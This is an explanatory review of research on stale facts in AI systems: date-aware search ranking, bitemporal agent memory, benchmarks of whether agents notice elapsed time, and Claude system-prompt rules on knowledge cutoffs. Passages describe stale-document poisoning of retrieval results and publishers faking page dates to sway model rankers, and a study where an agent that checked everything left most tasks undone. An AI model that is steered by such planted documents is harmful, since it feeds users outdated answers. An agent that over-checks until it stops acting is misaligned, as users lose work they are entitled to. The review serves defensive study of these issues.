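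Under the exponential model, a half-life of 14 days suits facts that last about 20 days on average. A position that people hold for four years on average needs a half-life of about 2.8 years. With that value, the year-old document scores 0.79 and the day-old one 0.72, which puts them in the right order. But a search index may contain prices, job titles and laws, and no single half-life suits them all.

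Grofsky also found that the settings have to fit the collection. In a test on 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities, ranking by similarity alone never put the newest relevant item in the top ten. The default formula did so for two of five queries, and a version with more weight on recency did so for three. On a log of 850,000 computer logins, the default failed on both queries, while a half-life of three days and more weight on recency succeeded on both. Both tests use very few queries, and they measure whether the search finds the newest item, not whether that item is right.

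Favoring recent documents in search also removes some good ones from the results. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for older documents to their search engine, which cut the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five from 88% to 50%. The share with a current document in the top five also fell, from 87% to 70%.

Many systems then pass the search results to a ranker, a model that puts them in a better order. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 rankers on questions about the latest state of a changing fact, such as who coaches the football club Tottenham Hotspur. Each question came with one right passage and 50 wrong ones, some outdated and others current but without the answer. Every passage had a timestamp.

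Between 84% and 98% of the wrong passages that rankers placed above the right one were outdated, but this share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 50 passages were outdated. The overall scores, which average 1 divided by the rank of the right passage, are clearer. A ranker that always put the right passage first would score 100. The best ranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, scored 66 when the question used words like "most recent" and 59 when only the present tense showed that the user wanted the current answer.

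An and colleagues also tried TempRALM, a method that adds a recency score to the similarity score. It raised the result on changing facts from 62 to 78 but lowered it on stable facts from 61 to 40. The passages about stable facts had random timestamps, so preferring recent ones could only do harm. The researchers then had a program repeatedly rewrite the ranker's instructions in response to its mistakes. One version scored 78 on changing facts and still 61 on stable ones. A ranker can therefore learn to use dates only where they matter, at least when every passage about a changing fact has a correct timestamp.

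The researchers behind *Stale-Document Poisoning* measured what happens to the answers themselves. Their ranker gives equal weight to similarity and the document's year, plus a small bonus for wording that marks a document as a replacement. With correct dates, it reduced the share of poisoned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points:

| Subject and model | Ranked by similarity | Ranked with dates |
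|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 54% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% | 61% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 56% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62% | 53% |

In every case, more than half of the answers were still poisoned. Without dates, the results ranged from four points better to one point worse. With wrong dates, the ranker never selected the current document, which made it worse than plain similarity search. This matters on the open web, where a page's date is often missing or wrong.

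Publishers also have a reason to make pages look new. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added invented publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them by relevance. They gave the lowest-ranked of 100 passages a date in 2025 and made each higher one a year older, back to 1926. All seven models preferred newer dates. Passages moved by two to five places on average, but one moved by 95. These are older models, and a hundred-year spread is extreme, but Fang and colleagues note that sites already reset their dates after trivial edits to climb in ordinary search results.

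### Who would record when a document expires?

The newest document isn't always the valid one, even when every date is correct. A law from 1969 may still be in force, and last week's amendment may not take effect until January. *Stale-Document Poisoning* therefore recommends storing each document with its effective date, the period when it is valid, or a link to the document that replaces it.

Some evidence suggests that this helps. According to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, VersionRAG, a system that tracks document versions, correctly answered 90% of questions about changing technical documents, against 58% for ordinary retrieval. The large models' near-perfect switching also suggests that they would use validity periods well. Obtaining those periods is harder, because an author rarely knows at publication when a text will stop being true, so somebody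 has to add an end date to the old record later.

In law, the issuing body supplies much of the information needed to date a rule. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, built a test from 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. An amendment to a customs rule states what it replaces and from when, so a program can work out when the old rule applied.

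Models still often failed when the source documents included these statements. In 116 of the questions, a misleading introduction presented the wrong version of a rule, and the model had to reject it and answer from the right one. The best of nine recent models did this 26.7% of the time. The task is much harder than choosing between two answers when the boundary is clearly shown. The documents mix Bangla and English and use two calendars, and an answer with the wrong date usually scored zero. The result suggests that a retrieval system should work out the validity period in advance and state it plainly, rather than leave the model to find it in the text.

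Medicine relies more on editors. Medical societies revise their guidelines every few years, and a guideline can go out of date in between. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points to reference services such as *BMJ Best Practice* and UpToDate, which revise their advice continuously. A recommendation may also end because of a change at another organisation. In an example from *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), a European urology guideline dropped one use of a cancer drug in 2025 after the drug lost its US approval for that use. A validity period based only on the European guideline would have ended too late. Official medical pages can also be hard for software to read. *Stale-Document Poisoning* reports that only 39 of its 87 medical sources could be copied automatically.

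An and colleagues got their start and end dates from Wikidata, where volunteers enter them for well-known people and organisations. They still had to check each fact against old versions of Wikipedia, because the two sites don't always change at the same time.

Software can also infer an end date. The system in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* retires a stored value when a newer statement about the same subject contradicts it. This needs no editor, but it works only if the newer statement reaches the system and is correct. If a site republishes the 2015 profile of Lars Holm under today's date, such a rule could replace Novak or Osei with Holm, who left in 2024.

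Nobody does this work for most web pages. The trade magazine has no reason to update its March 2024 article to say that Novak left in June 2026. Aldine Freight knows the date but doesn't control the article. For such pages, a system can at best store when somebody last confirmed the fact and use how often such facts change to estimate whether it still holds.

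## Tests of agent memory that holds old and new versions of a fact

An agent can add end dates to its own stored memories, though not to a magazine's web page. A bitemporal store keeps these end dates, along with a record of what the memory contained before each change.

### One fact in a bitemporal store

Suppose an agent learns on 10 March 2025 that Petra Novak heads Aldine Freight. On 20 September 2026 it reads that Daniel Osei took over on 1 August. On 5 October it finds an official notice that dates the handover to 1 July. The store now holds five rows (each period again excludes its end date):

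| Row | Chief executive | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded from | Recorded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Novak | 1 March 2024 | Open | 10 March 2025 | 20 September 2026 |
| 2 | Novak | 1 March 2024 | 1 August 2026 | 20 September 2026 | 5 October 2026 |
| 3 | Osei | 1 August 2026 | Open | 20 September 2026 | 5 October 2026 |
| 4 | Novak | 1 March 2024 | 1 July 2026 | 5 October 2026 | Open |
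| 5 | Osei | 1 July 2026 | Open | 5 October 2026 | Open |

In September the agent learns of a change at the firm, so the store closes Novak's valid time and adds Osei. Novak remains the right answer for 2025. In October the agent learns that its record was wrong, though nothing has changed at the firm, so the store ends the record time of rows 2 and 3 and adds rows 4 and 5 with the right date, without deleting anything.

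To find out what the agent believed on day X about day Y, a program looks for the row whose record time includes X and whose valid time includes Y. If the agent sent Novak a contract on 16 September 2026, row 1 shows that it still believed Novak was in charge that day. Row 5 shows that the agent now believes Osei was in charge that day. A store that keeps only the latest version can't show why the agent chose Novak.

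In *TGMS*, Zhang (2026) tested a store with separate commands for closing and correcting a fact. Zhang inserted corrections into a record of messages between users, then asked about the belief before or after each correction. The model Qwen2.5-14B translated the questions into commands and got 89.7% right over three runs of 13 questions. Two systems that kept only the latest state scored zero. They couldn't answer the seven questions about earlier beliefs, but they also failed the six about current ones, so missing history doesn't fully explain their result. In a later run with different settings, the score on these questions rose from 38% with a 7-billion-parameter model to 100% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

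### From databases to agent memory

The idea is about forty years old. *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases* (Snodgrass and Ahn, 1985) proposed clear definitions for terms about time that earlier authors had used inconsistently. Their *Temporal Databases* (1985) sorted databases into four types by how much information about time each could represent. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, gained support for valid time and record time in 2011.

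*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) brought the method to agent memory. Its system stores each fact with four timestamps, for the start and end of its valid time and of its record time. It uses the date of a message to interpret phrases such as "two weeks ago". When a new fact arrives, a language model compares it with similar stored facts. If two facts contradict each other, the system ends the older fact's valid time where the newer one's begins. It always gives priority to new information. The paper describes no separate operation for correcting a mistake, so an error can look like something that used to be true.

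*ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a later store with a similar set of dates. Wang focuses on how a store should settle a contradiction, such as a record that a patient takes penicillin followed by one that the patient takes amoxicillin. The store could keep the latest record or the one with higher confidence, wait for a clinician, or apply a fixed rule. Wang's design always puts the losing fact in an audit row, where a program can still find it. Wang also warns that a language model may settle the same contradiction differently a second time, so the store should log each decision.

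### When the old version stays in the results

A memory store can have every date right and still give the model an old fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 facts from TempLAMA that changed between 2010 and 2020, using 424 to tune the methods and 468 for the test. Each version of a fact became a short statement, such as "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". Each method stored the statements in date order, then had to find the answer to a question such as which team Sagan plays for now.

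The old and new versions of the fact match the question about equally well. Search by embedding similarity put an old version first for 53.0% of the questions and the current one first for 46.4%. Re-sorting the two closest matches by date raised the share with the current version first to 92.5%, but for 97.4% of the questions, the top five results still contained both a current and an old version.

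Murshed then gave the top five results to two models and scored their answers. The last two methods in the table match the name in the question against the store and put the newest statement about that subject first. They differ only in whether the store overwrites older statements.

| Method | Current version first | Old and current versions in top five | Qwen2.5-14B right | GLM-4.6 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
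| Similarity search | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| Similarity search, re-sorted by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| Name matching, keeps everything | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Name matching, overwrites | 98.9% | 0% | 98.3% | 97.9% |

Re-sorting doubled the share of correct top results but made Qwen's answers much worse. The two name-matching methods returned the same first result for all 468 questions, yet Qwen's accuracy differed by 65.6 points between them and GLM's by 29.5. This difference must come from the other four results. A developer who checks only the top result would rate the two methods as equal.

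The order of the results also affected Qwen's accuracy. When Murshed reversed the lists, re-sorting by date raised it by 13.9 points over plain similarity search instead of lowering it by 22.9. Qwen may simply favour whichever result comes last.

The models saw no dates in these runs. When Murshed added the year to each statement, Qwen scored 98.3% with both name-matching methods, and GLM's gap shrank to 1.5 points. Both models then answered about 96% of questions correctly even with plain similarity search. Showing dates is therefore a simple alternative to overwriting, as long as the dates are reliable. Using dates is easier in this test than it would often be in practice, because the newest statement is always the current one.

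Smaller models may need more help. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number meant a newer fact. With the current fact and three unrelated ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the old version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the models gave the old value. But the updates were invented, as when Thomas Kyd replaced Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The old values often matched common knowledge, so the models may have given them because they were familiar rather than because they were older.

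### Recognising that two statements concern the same fact

A memory store can overwrite an old version of a fact only if it matches the new statement to that fact. Full names make this easy, but people often shorten a name after its first use, so "Marcelo Ebrard" becomes "Ebrard". A store that fails to link the two names keeps both versions as if they were unrelated, while one that mistakes two people for the same person overwrites something that is still true.

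Murshed measured the cost by replacing the full name with a short form in every statement after the first. The table shows how often the current version came first:

| How the store recognises the same fact | Full names | Short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Exact match of the full name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similar spelling | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| A list of every short form | 97.2% | 77.6% |
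| Perfect knowledge of which fact is meant | 97.9% | 82.7% |
| Similar spelling, applied to the question too | 98.9% | 83.1% |

Even perfect recognition reached only 82.7% with short names, because similarity search had trouble matching the full name in the question to a short name in the store. Matching names in the question as well as in the statements partly solved this.

Real conversations would be harder still, because almost every subject in the test has only one fact, so matching names is nearly enough. A memory in real use has to keep Novak's job separate from Novak's home address, and a second job doesn't always end the first. In a wider test that included facts with several valid values at once, a store with one slot per fact kept 89% of those values, while a search over all statements, weighted towards recent ones, kept 94%.

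Murshed also used 150 of the facts to test three existing memory systems (including Graphiti, the engine behind Zep) and a reimplementation of ERASE, a published method. Qwen2.5-14B managed the memories and answered the questions without seeing dates.

| System | Right answers, full names | Right answers, short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Mem0, version 2.0.11 | 62.7% | 58.0% |
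| Mem0, version 0.1.118 | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Graphiti, default search | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| ERASE | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| Name matching, overwrites | 100% | 92.0% |

Graphiti marked 157 of 179 superseded facts as no longer valid, but its default search did not use these marks. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) makes the same criticism of Zep. The newer version of Mem0 no longer had the step that decides whether a new memory should update an old one. ERASE lets a model edit or delete stored facts that resemble the new one. When Qwen made these decisions, it sometimes deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention. For 13.3% of the facts, no version was left in the results. When GLM-4.6 made the decisions instead, the share of correct answers with full names rose to 98.0%.

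The name-matching method had an advantage because Murshed gave it a list of all the subjects. The Graphiti result is more useful to developers because using the dates already in the store raised accuracy by 30 points or more.

### Changes that nobody announces

Each update in *StaleBench* states the new value outright, but in conversation people often reveal a change only indirectly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios with indirect changes, each hidden in a long history of unrelated conversations.

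In half of the scenarios, the old and new messages concern the same thing. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the other half, a change in one area undermines a belief about another. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant has to infer that the user can't cycle for now.

Each scenario comes with three questions, asked separately. One asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumes the old situation still holds and requests a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third asks for this week's commute plan without mentioning the bike or the leg, so a good answer has to account for the injury unprompted.

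The table averages the two halves of the test. Zep and CUPMem, the researchers' own remedy, both ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the false premise | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
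| Zep | 6.5% | 0.5% | 11.0% | 6.0% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any other existing system, but it usually accepted false premises and recognised more changes than it acted on. These models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

With LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems, the search returned the new message for 67.8% of the questions that required action, but the answers to 78.6% of those questions were still wrong. When LightMem stored a new message, it usually found the old memory but marked only 3.3% of the old memories it found as needing an update.

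Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who had got used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the expected answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user could be on holiday, so it would be sensible for a model to ask where they are.

CUPMem revises old memories as soon as new information arrives. It extracts possible changes from each conversation, then looks for old memories in the same category and in other categories the change might affect, as a move could affect a commute. A language model decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. Answers rely only on memories that are still active.

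This memory raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through better recognition and resistance to false premises. But marking a memory as stale doesn't ensure that a weak model will plan around the change. GPT-4o-mini's score for acting on a change was only 32% when both messages concerned the same thing and 43% when the effect was indirect, while Gemini scored 71% and 55% without this memory.

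Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, use a program that checks a draft answer before the user sees it. The program looks for outdated claims in the draft, then lists what has changed about the user and tests the draft against each change. The second check is needed because a list of weekend activities, for example, can assume that the user lives in Seattle without naming the city. When GPT-5.5 looked only for outdated claims, it found the outdated assumption in only 38% of the open-ended answers.

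With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, the program's checks raised the overall score on *STALE* from 39.5% to 73.6%, and the score for acting on a change from 56% to 78%. Sun and He also report 87.9% for a version that saw all three questions about a scenario together, but an assistant wouldn't normally see them that way. But on examples where nothing had changed, the program still rewrote 80% of the answers, mostly to add a question for the user. A version that made only repairs rewrote 3% and scored 72.3% on *STALE*. The method brought no clear gain on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

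All these scenarios contain a message that hints at the change, whereas a fact can also expire while nobody writes anything.

### Old values that return

The cyclist's leg will probably heal, and the old commute may become possible again. A store therefore has to allow for a superseded value becoming true again, but it shouldn't restore one just because the agent has seen it again.

*When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) tested the second problem on 130 changes taken from software fixes, each with an old and a new value. A memory that retired the old value when the new one arrived produced right answers 98.5% of the time. Yadav then fed every old statement into the memory again, as if the agent had reopened an outdated file. The memory treated each one as a new change and restored the old value. Its accuracy fell to 10.8%, while that of ordinary similarity search fell only from 61.5% to 53.1%.

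Stopping the store from restoring any value it had already retired brought accuracy back to 97.7%, but this rule would also block a genuine return to an old value. Yadav proves that no fixed rule can handle both cases if the store receives only the values and their order. Suppose the agent reads "Novak", then "Osei", then "Novak" again. The correct answer is Osei if the agent has reopened an old article, but Novak if Novak has come back. The input is the same in both cases, so a fixed rule must give the same answer and be wrong in one of them.

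More information can show whether an old value has really returned. An article written in March 2024 can't report Novak's return in October 2026, even if the agent opens it that month, so a store that keeps reliable writing dates can reject it. A notice that announces a return is evidence of a real change. Without such evidence, the better default depends on how often the value returns. The guard suits a chief executive's post, but not a road that keeps closing and reopening.

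Yadav had the memory reread every old statement, so the drop to 10.8% shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, produced the answers, and an even smaller model from the same family graded them. Yadav designed the guard after seeing the failure and tested it on the same cases. Yadav also works for a company that develops memory software.

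### Overwriting or keeping history

Overwriting old values works well for questions about the present. *TEPA* (2026) reports 89.0% accuracy for a store that replaced each old value with the latest one. A more elaborate system that retires old memories got the same score, and a system that added statements without replacing any got 58.3%. In another test by Yadav, accuracy was 95.4% when the prompt contained only current values and 84.6% when it also gave the old ones in the form "was A; is now B".

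Overwriting an old fact destroys the evidence an agent needs to undo a mistake, explain an earlier action or answer a question about the past. It also forces a choice when two sources disagree and nothing shows which is right. *StateFuse* (2026) tested this in simulation. Agents whose memory reduced each conflict to one value acted confidently on a wrong value 40% of the time, while agents whose memory showed the conflict never did so once they could check the facts. Simpler stores that kept conflicts visible did equally well, so the benefit came from showing the conflict and letting the agent hold back, not from the particular design.

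A store can get most of both benefits by keeping every version but returning only the current ones unless a question is about the past. *MoM* (2026) takes this approach, as do Niksarli and Baheti, whose store has one search index for current versions and another for all versions.

Searching the history well is a separate problem. In a very small test by Niksarli and Baheti, a search of the current index found the answer to five of eight questions about time, but a search of the full index found only three. The full search collects the 100 closest matches, removes those that were not valid on the requested date, and ranks the rest by similarity alone. Niksarli and Baheti suggest also ranking these by how close they are to that date.

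## Tests of whether agents notice that time has passed

In *STALE*, messages hint at a change, but often an agent gets no such hint. When a user returns to a conversation after a month, the text is the same as before, and a language model has no clock of its own to show how much time has passed. The agent has to get the time from another source, work out how old its last observation is, and decide whether that observation is still good enough to use.

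An agent can make two opposite mistakes. Under-checking means trusting an old reading when the value has probably changed. For example, an agent looks up the waiting time at a restaurant and repeats the same figure when the user asks again three hours later. Over-checking means looking up something that can't have changed, such as the radius of the Earth, which wastes time and money.

### Calling a tool again or using the last result

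Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built a test of both mistakes called TicToc. It has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. In each one, the agent has already used a tool, and the user's last question is one that the earlier result would answer if it still held. GPT-4o wrote the conversations from hand-made examples, and the researchers removed faulty ones. Each conversation comes in three versions that differ only in the pause before the last question. The average pause depends on how fast things change in the scenario:

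| Scenario | Short pause | Medium pause | Long pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity (baggage rules, facts about planets) | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Medium sensitivity (hotel rates, film showtimes) | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| High sensitivity (auction prices, restaurant waits) | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer directly. The researchers kept only the 3,016 of 5,592 versions on which these people were confident and nearly unanimous.

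The score is the average of two percentages: how often a model calls the tool when people wanted a call, and how often it refrains when they didn't. A model that always calls gets 100% and 0%, which averages to 50%. A model that never calls, or decides by tossing a coin, also gets 50%.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. The three versions of a conversation look identical without them, so the models could hardly have done much better. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. A model would score 65% if it called the tool in 80% of the cases that needed it and in half of those that didn't. The models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, six sizes of Qwen3, and small Llama and Ministral models, all now more than a year old.

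Most models responded to the timestamps by calling tools more often, whether or not people thought a call was needed. Trouble subtracting times doesn't explain this, because when Cheng and colleagues also gave the elapsed time in words, such as "2 minutes passed", only a few models improved, by at most four points. The models also made more calls in longer conversations, even when the pauses were similarly long, so they may treat the number of messages as a sign of how much time has passed.

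Letting the Qwen3 models reason first hardly helped. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces contained a timestamp, and at most 16% contained any word about time. The smaller models also didn't always act on their reasoning. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen3-1.7B called the tool after reasoning that it should answer directly. These cases accounted for 61% of its unnecessary calls.

### What prompting and training changed

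A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer instruction with examples of when to call a tool helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but made little difference to most other models.

Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. They trained five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 50 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 26. All five improved greatly on these new scenarios, so they can't just have memorised which subjects need checking again. But GPT-4o wrote all the conversations in the same way, so it is unclear whether the improvement carries over to real ones.

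In *TIME*, Das (2026) also got large gains by training four Qwen3 models on dialogues with timestamps. Some turns contained only a new time, to represent silence. On 77 short test dialogues, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 37.4 to 64.8 out of 100. Only 11 of these dialogues directly test whether a model reconsiders its assumptions after a gap. Others cover topics such as impossible dates and time zones. Another language model judged each reply against the criterion for success, without seeing the dialogue.

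### An appointment that passes during a break

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent changes its advice as time passes, whereas TicToc records only whether it looks something up. In one example, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the assistant stores the booking with notes on fasting, documents and resting early. The user later asks how to plan the evening. If the user asks on 5 May, a good answer helps them prepare. By 5 June the date has passed, and nothing on record shows whether the user attended, missed or moved the appointment. The assistant should then leave out the preparations and not guess what happened.

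The researchers wrote similar episodes in Chinese for 19 types of event, such as visa interviews and driving tests, and collected 940 responses from five models. They supplied the time in five ways:

- The model could call a clock tool.
- The prompt gave the current date.
- The conversation already contained a reading from the clock.
- A note gave the current date and the event date, and stated whether the event date had passed.
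- The user asked for advice as of a named date.

The next table covers the first of these, with the event 30 or 120 days in the past. The totals vary because the automated judge could not reach a verdict on every answer. The last column counts only responses in which the model called the clock.

| Model | Called the clock | Still treated the event as upcoming | Gave acceptable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
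| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28 of 28 | 0 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
| hy3 | 25 of 28 | 5 of 26 | 17 of 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 of 28 | 21 of 25 | 3 of 23 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 25 of 28 | 22 of 26 | 3 of 23 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 0 of 28 | 25 of 26 | No clock calls |

The first four models nearly always fetched the time and answered direct questions about dates almost perfectly. Of the 346 responses in which these models had the current date from the clock or the prompt, 342 included visible reasoning that the event date had passed, but 116 of those 342 still advised the user to prepare for the event. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5 produced 111 of these 116 responses, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none.

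In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted that 6 May had passed, then told the user to copy out the details for 6 May and try again tomorrow. The saved record contained an old plan to rest "tonight" and continue the next day. Su and colleagues suggest that models read such words as if someone had just written them. When the conversation already contained the clock reading, stale advice was more common after a longer break, rising from 18 of 93 responses after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days.

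The way the time reached the model made a large difference:

| How the model got the time | Stale advice | Stale advice in matching cases with only a clock tool |
|---|---|---|
| Current date in the prompt | 28 of 118 | 71 of 118 |
| Clock reading already in the conversation | 32 of 124 | 73 of 124 |
| Note stating that the event date had passed | 0 of 123 | 73 of 123 |
| User asked for advice as of a named date | 0 of 69 | No matched comparison |

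Stating the relation between the two dates removed the error, much as large models handled outdated documents well once the prompt gave a validity boundary. The researchers conclude that models struggle to work out this relation for themselves, but the main difficulty may instead be giving the date enough weight when they write the answer. The 342 correct statements in the reasoning show that the models had usually worked out the relation already. They also gave no stale advice when the user's request named the date without stating how it related to the event (last row of the table).

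With the note, agents sometimes made another error by assuming that the event had taken place, though the record left this open. A word filter found wording that suggested this in 102 of 189 answers, but the true number is probably lower because the filter also counted cautious mentions. A program could easily add to the note that the outcome is unknown, but the study did not try this.

Two automated judges agreed on whether the advice treated the event as upcoming in 366 of 379 answers, but no people checked the scores. Individual results were also somewhat unstable, with the label staying the same in only 35 of the 48 cases that the researchers repeated several times.

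### Supplying elapsed time through a separate channel

A time written in the prompt can get lost in a long conversation, and other text can contradict it. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, therefore fed elapsed time directly into a model's activations. Their program turns the number of seconds into 31 values, namely its logarithm and 15 pairs of sine and cosine waves, from fast to slow. From these it calculates a scale γ and a shift β for each of 35 places in the model, and changes the activation *h* there to

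*h*′ = *h* + α(γ*h* + β)

Here α is a learned gate that starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The researchers froze the original weights of Qwen2.5-3B and trained only these additions and a small adapter, together about 0.3% of all parameters.

Each test question describes a situation and offers four actions. For instance, the prompt might specify how long a saved result remains valid, and the model has to choose between using the result and refreshing it. The model chose correctly 93% of the time when given the true elapsed time, 55% when the time was set to zero, and 33% when the time was taken from another question. When that wrong time pointed to a different one of the four actions, the model chose that action in about 91% of cases. The model therefore uses the elapsed time it is given, so a faulty clock would mislead it.

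The separate channel was not more accurate than text. A version trained with the elapsed time written in the prompt scored 99%. Without training, the model scored 37% with or without the written time. The trained channel also carried over poorly to questions about when a usage quota resets, which had appeared in training only in combination with other rules. Accuracy on these questions was about 51%.

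These results don't generalize far beyond the test, because every prompt supplies the time limit. The model has to compare the elapsed time with that limit, and Siavoshian and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code does this without error. In TicToc, by contrast, a model has to know that a restaurant's waiting time goes out of date sooner than an airline's baggage rules. *ChronoState* doesn't test such knowledge, but it shows that a small model can learn to act on a time that users can't see or edit, provided that the clock is right and the questions resemble those it was trained on.

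### Newer agents and the clock

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) ran a related test on more recent models. They asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how long they had taken over 23 tasks they had just finished. When Sol could see the session's tool timings and timestamps, its estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. With every such cue removed, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and was about 2.6 for the other two. Much of the error for Sol and Astra came from short questions, but even the newest agents clearly depend on written cues about time. The test only covers how long their own work took, so it doesn't show whether they would reuse an old price.

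An agent that can look at a clock also has to remember to do so. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) runs agents through a simulated week with tasks such as taking asthma medication at 21:00. They see the clock only when they ask for it. The best score, which accounts for both missed tasks and false alarms, was 65.1%. Automatic reminders every 30 minutes helped agents catch more changes in hidden sources such as email, but also led to many actions that weren't due. The eight models tested included GPT-5.4 but none of the three newer models in *AgentTime*.

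### Is human preference the right standard?

TicToc counts a decision as correct if it matches what people would want. This has some advantages, since the annotators agreed closely with one another and people can consider things that are hard to quantify, such as the annoyance of waiting for an unnecessary search.

But the right decision also depends on how bad a check is compared with an error, which the survey didn't specify. Suppose a hotel's price lasts ten days on average and the agent checked it three hours ago. The chance that it has changed is about 1.2%. By the rule for when to check, the agent should answer directly if a check is 5% as bad as an error, and should check if it is 1% as bad. The conversation and the pause are identical in both cases, so a single human label can't be right for both.

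*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* describes an agent that remembers a delivery address from 60 days ago. The agent can use the address for routine documents without checking it, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. In an experiment that changed only the size of the possible loss, the paper's program checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases.

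The same paper shows that too much checking can keep an agent from completing its tasks. In one simulated set of apps, an agent that never checked its memory completed 35.5% of its tasks and did harm in 19.5%. When it checked everything, harm fell to 8.5%, but it completed only 11% of the tasks, partly because it often ended up not acting. The program that weighed each check completed 28% and did harm in 10%. TicToc's score can't capture this trade-off because it gives equal weight to a needless call and a missed one. It also leaves out the 46% of cases on which people were unsure, where a calculation would be most useful.

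Calculating whether to check a fact again requires its change rate and the loss from being wrong, and for most facts nobody has measured either. Human judgement is a sensible source for the loss, since users know best how much a mistake would hurt them. It is less reliable for the chance that something has changed, which can be measured from records of past changes. TicToc can't test how well its annotators judge that chance, because its conversations are invented and have no true current value to compare with the old one. A better test would use real data that changes, state the loss from each error and check, and score agents by their total loss.

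When information has a fixed expiry time, whether it is still valid doesn't depend on anyone's preference. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents temporary links and login tokens that expire on a simulated clock, and a program checked whether the agents used them in time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of 38 models, succeeding in 77.8% of attempts. Not all failures were errors about time, because some happened when an agent copied a link incorrectly.

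If someone can set a sensible lifetime for each kind of fact, a scheduler can do the rechecking without relying on the model to notice that time has passed. *ChurnBench* (2026) compared agents with and without a refresh schedule, using stored data that was 28 days old. Agents without a schedule made 45 errors due to outdated data in 180 tasks, while those with one made four. The schedule renewed some items daily but left contract terms alone for 30 days, so as long as those lifetimes were right, it avoided both using outdated data and rechecking data that was still current.

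## How deployed assistants state the age of what they know

Users usually learn how old an assistant's information is only if the assistant states it. The developer's training and system prompt influence whether it does.

### What developers tell assistants about dates

Anthropic publishes some of the system prompts behind its Claude apps. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the version of 1 September 2026, which has a slot where the app inserts the current date and time. It gives the end of June 2026 as the model's "reliable knowledge cutoff". Anthropic asks the model to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would if they were talking to someone from the current date. It also sets rules for anything that may have changed since:

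- For current facts, such as who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, add that this may be outdated, and point the user to web search.
- If a user mentions an event from after the cutoff, Claude should neither confirm nor deny it unless it can search.
- If Claude can't verify a name, figure or web address, it should tell the user.
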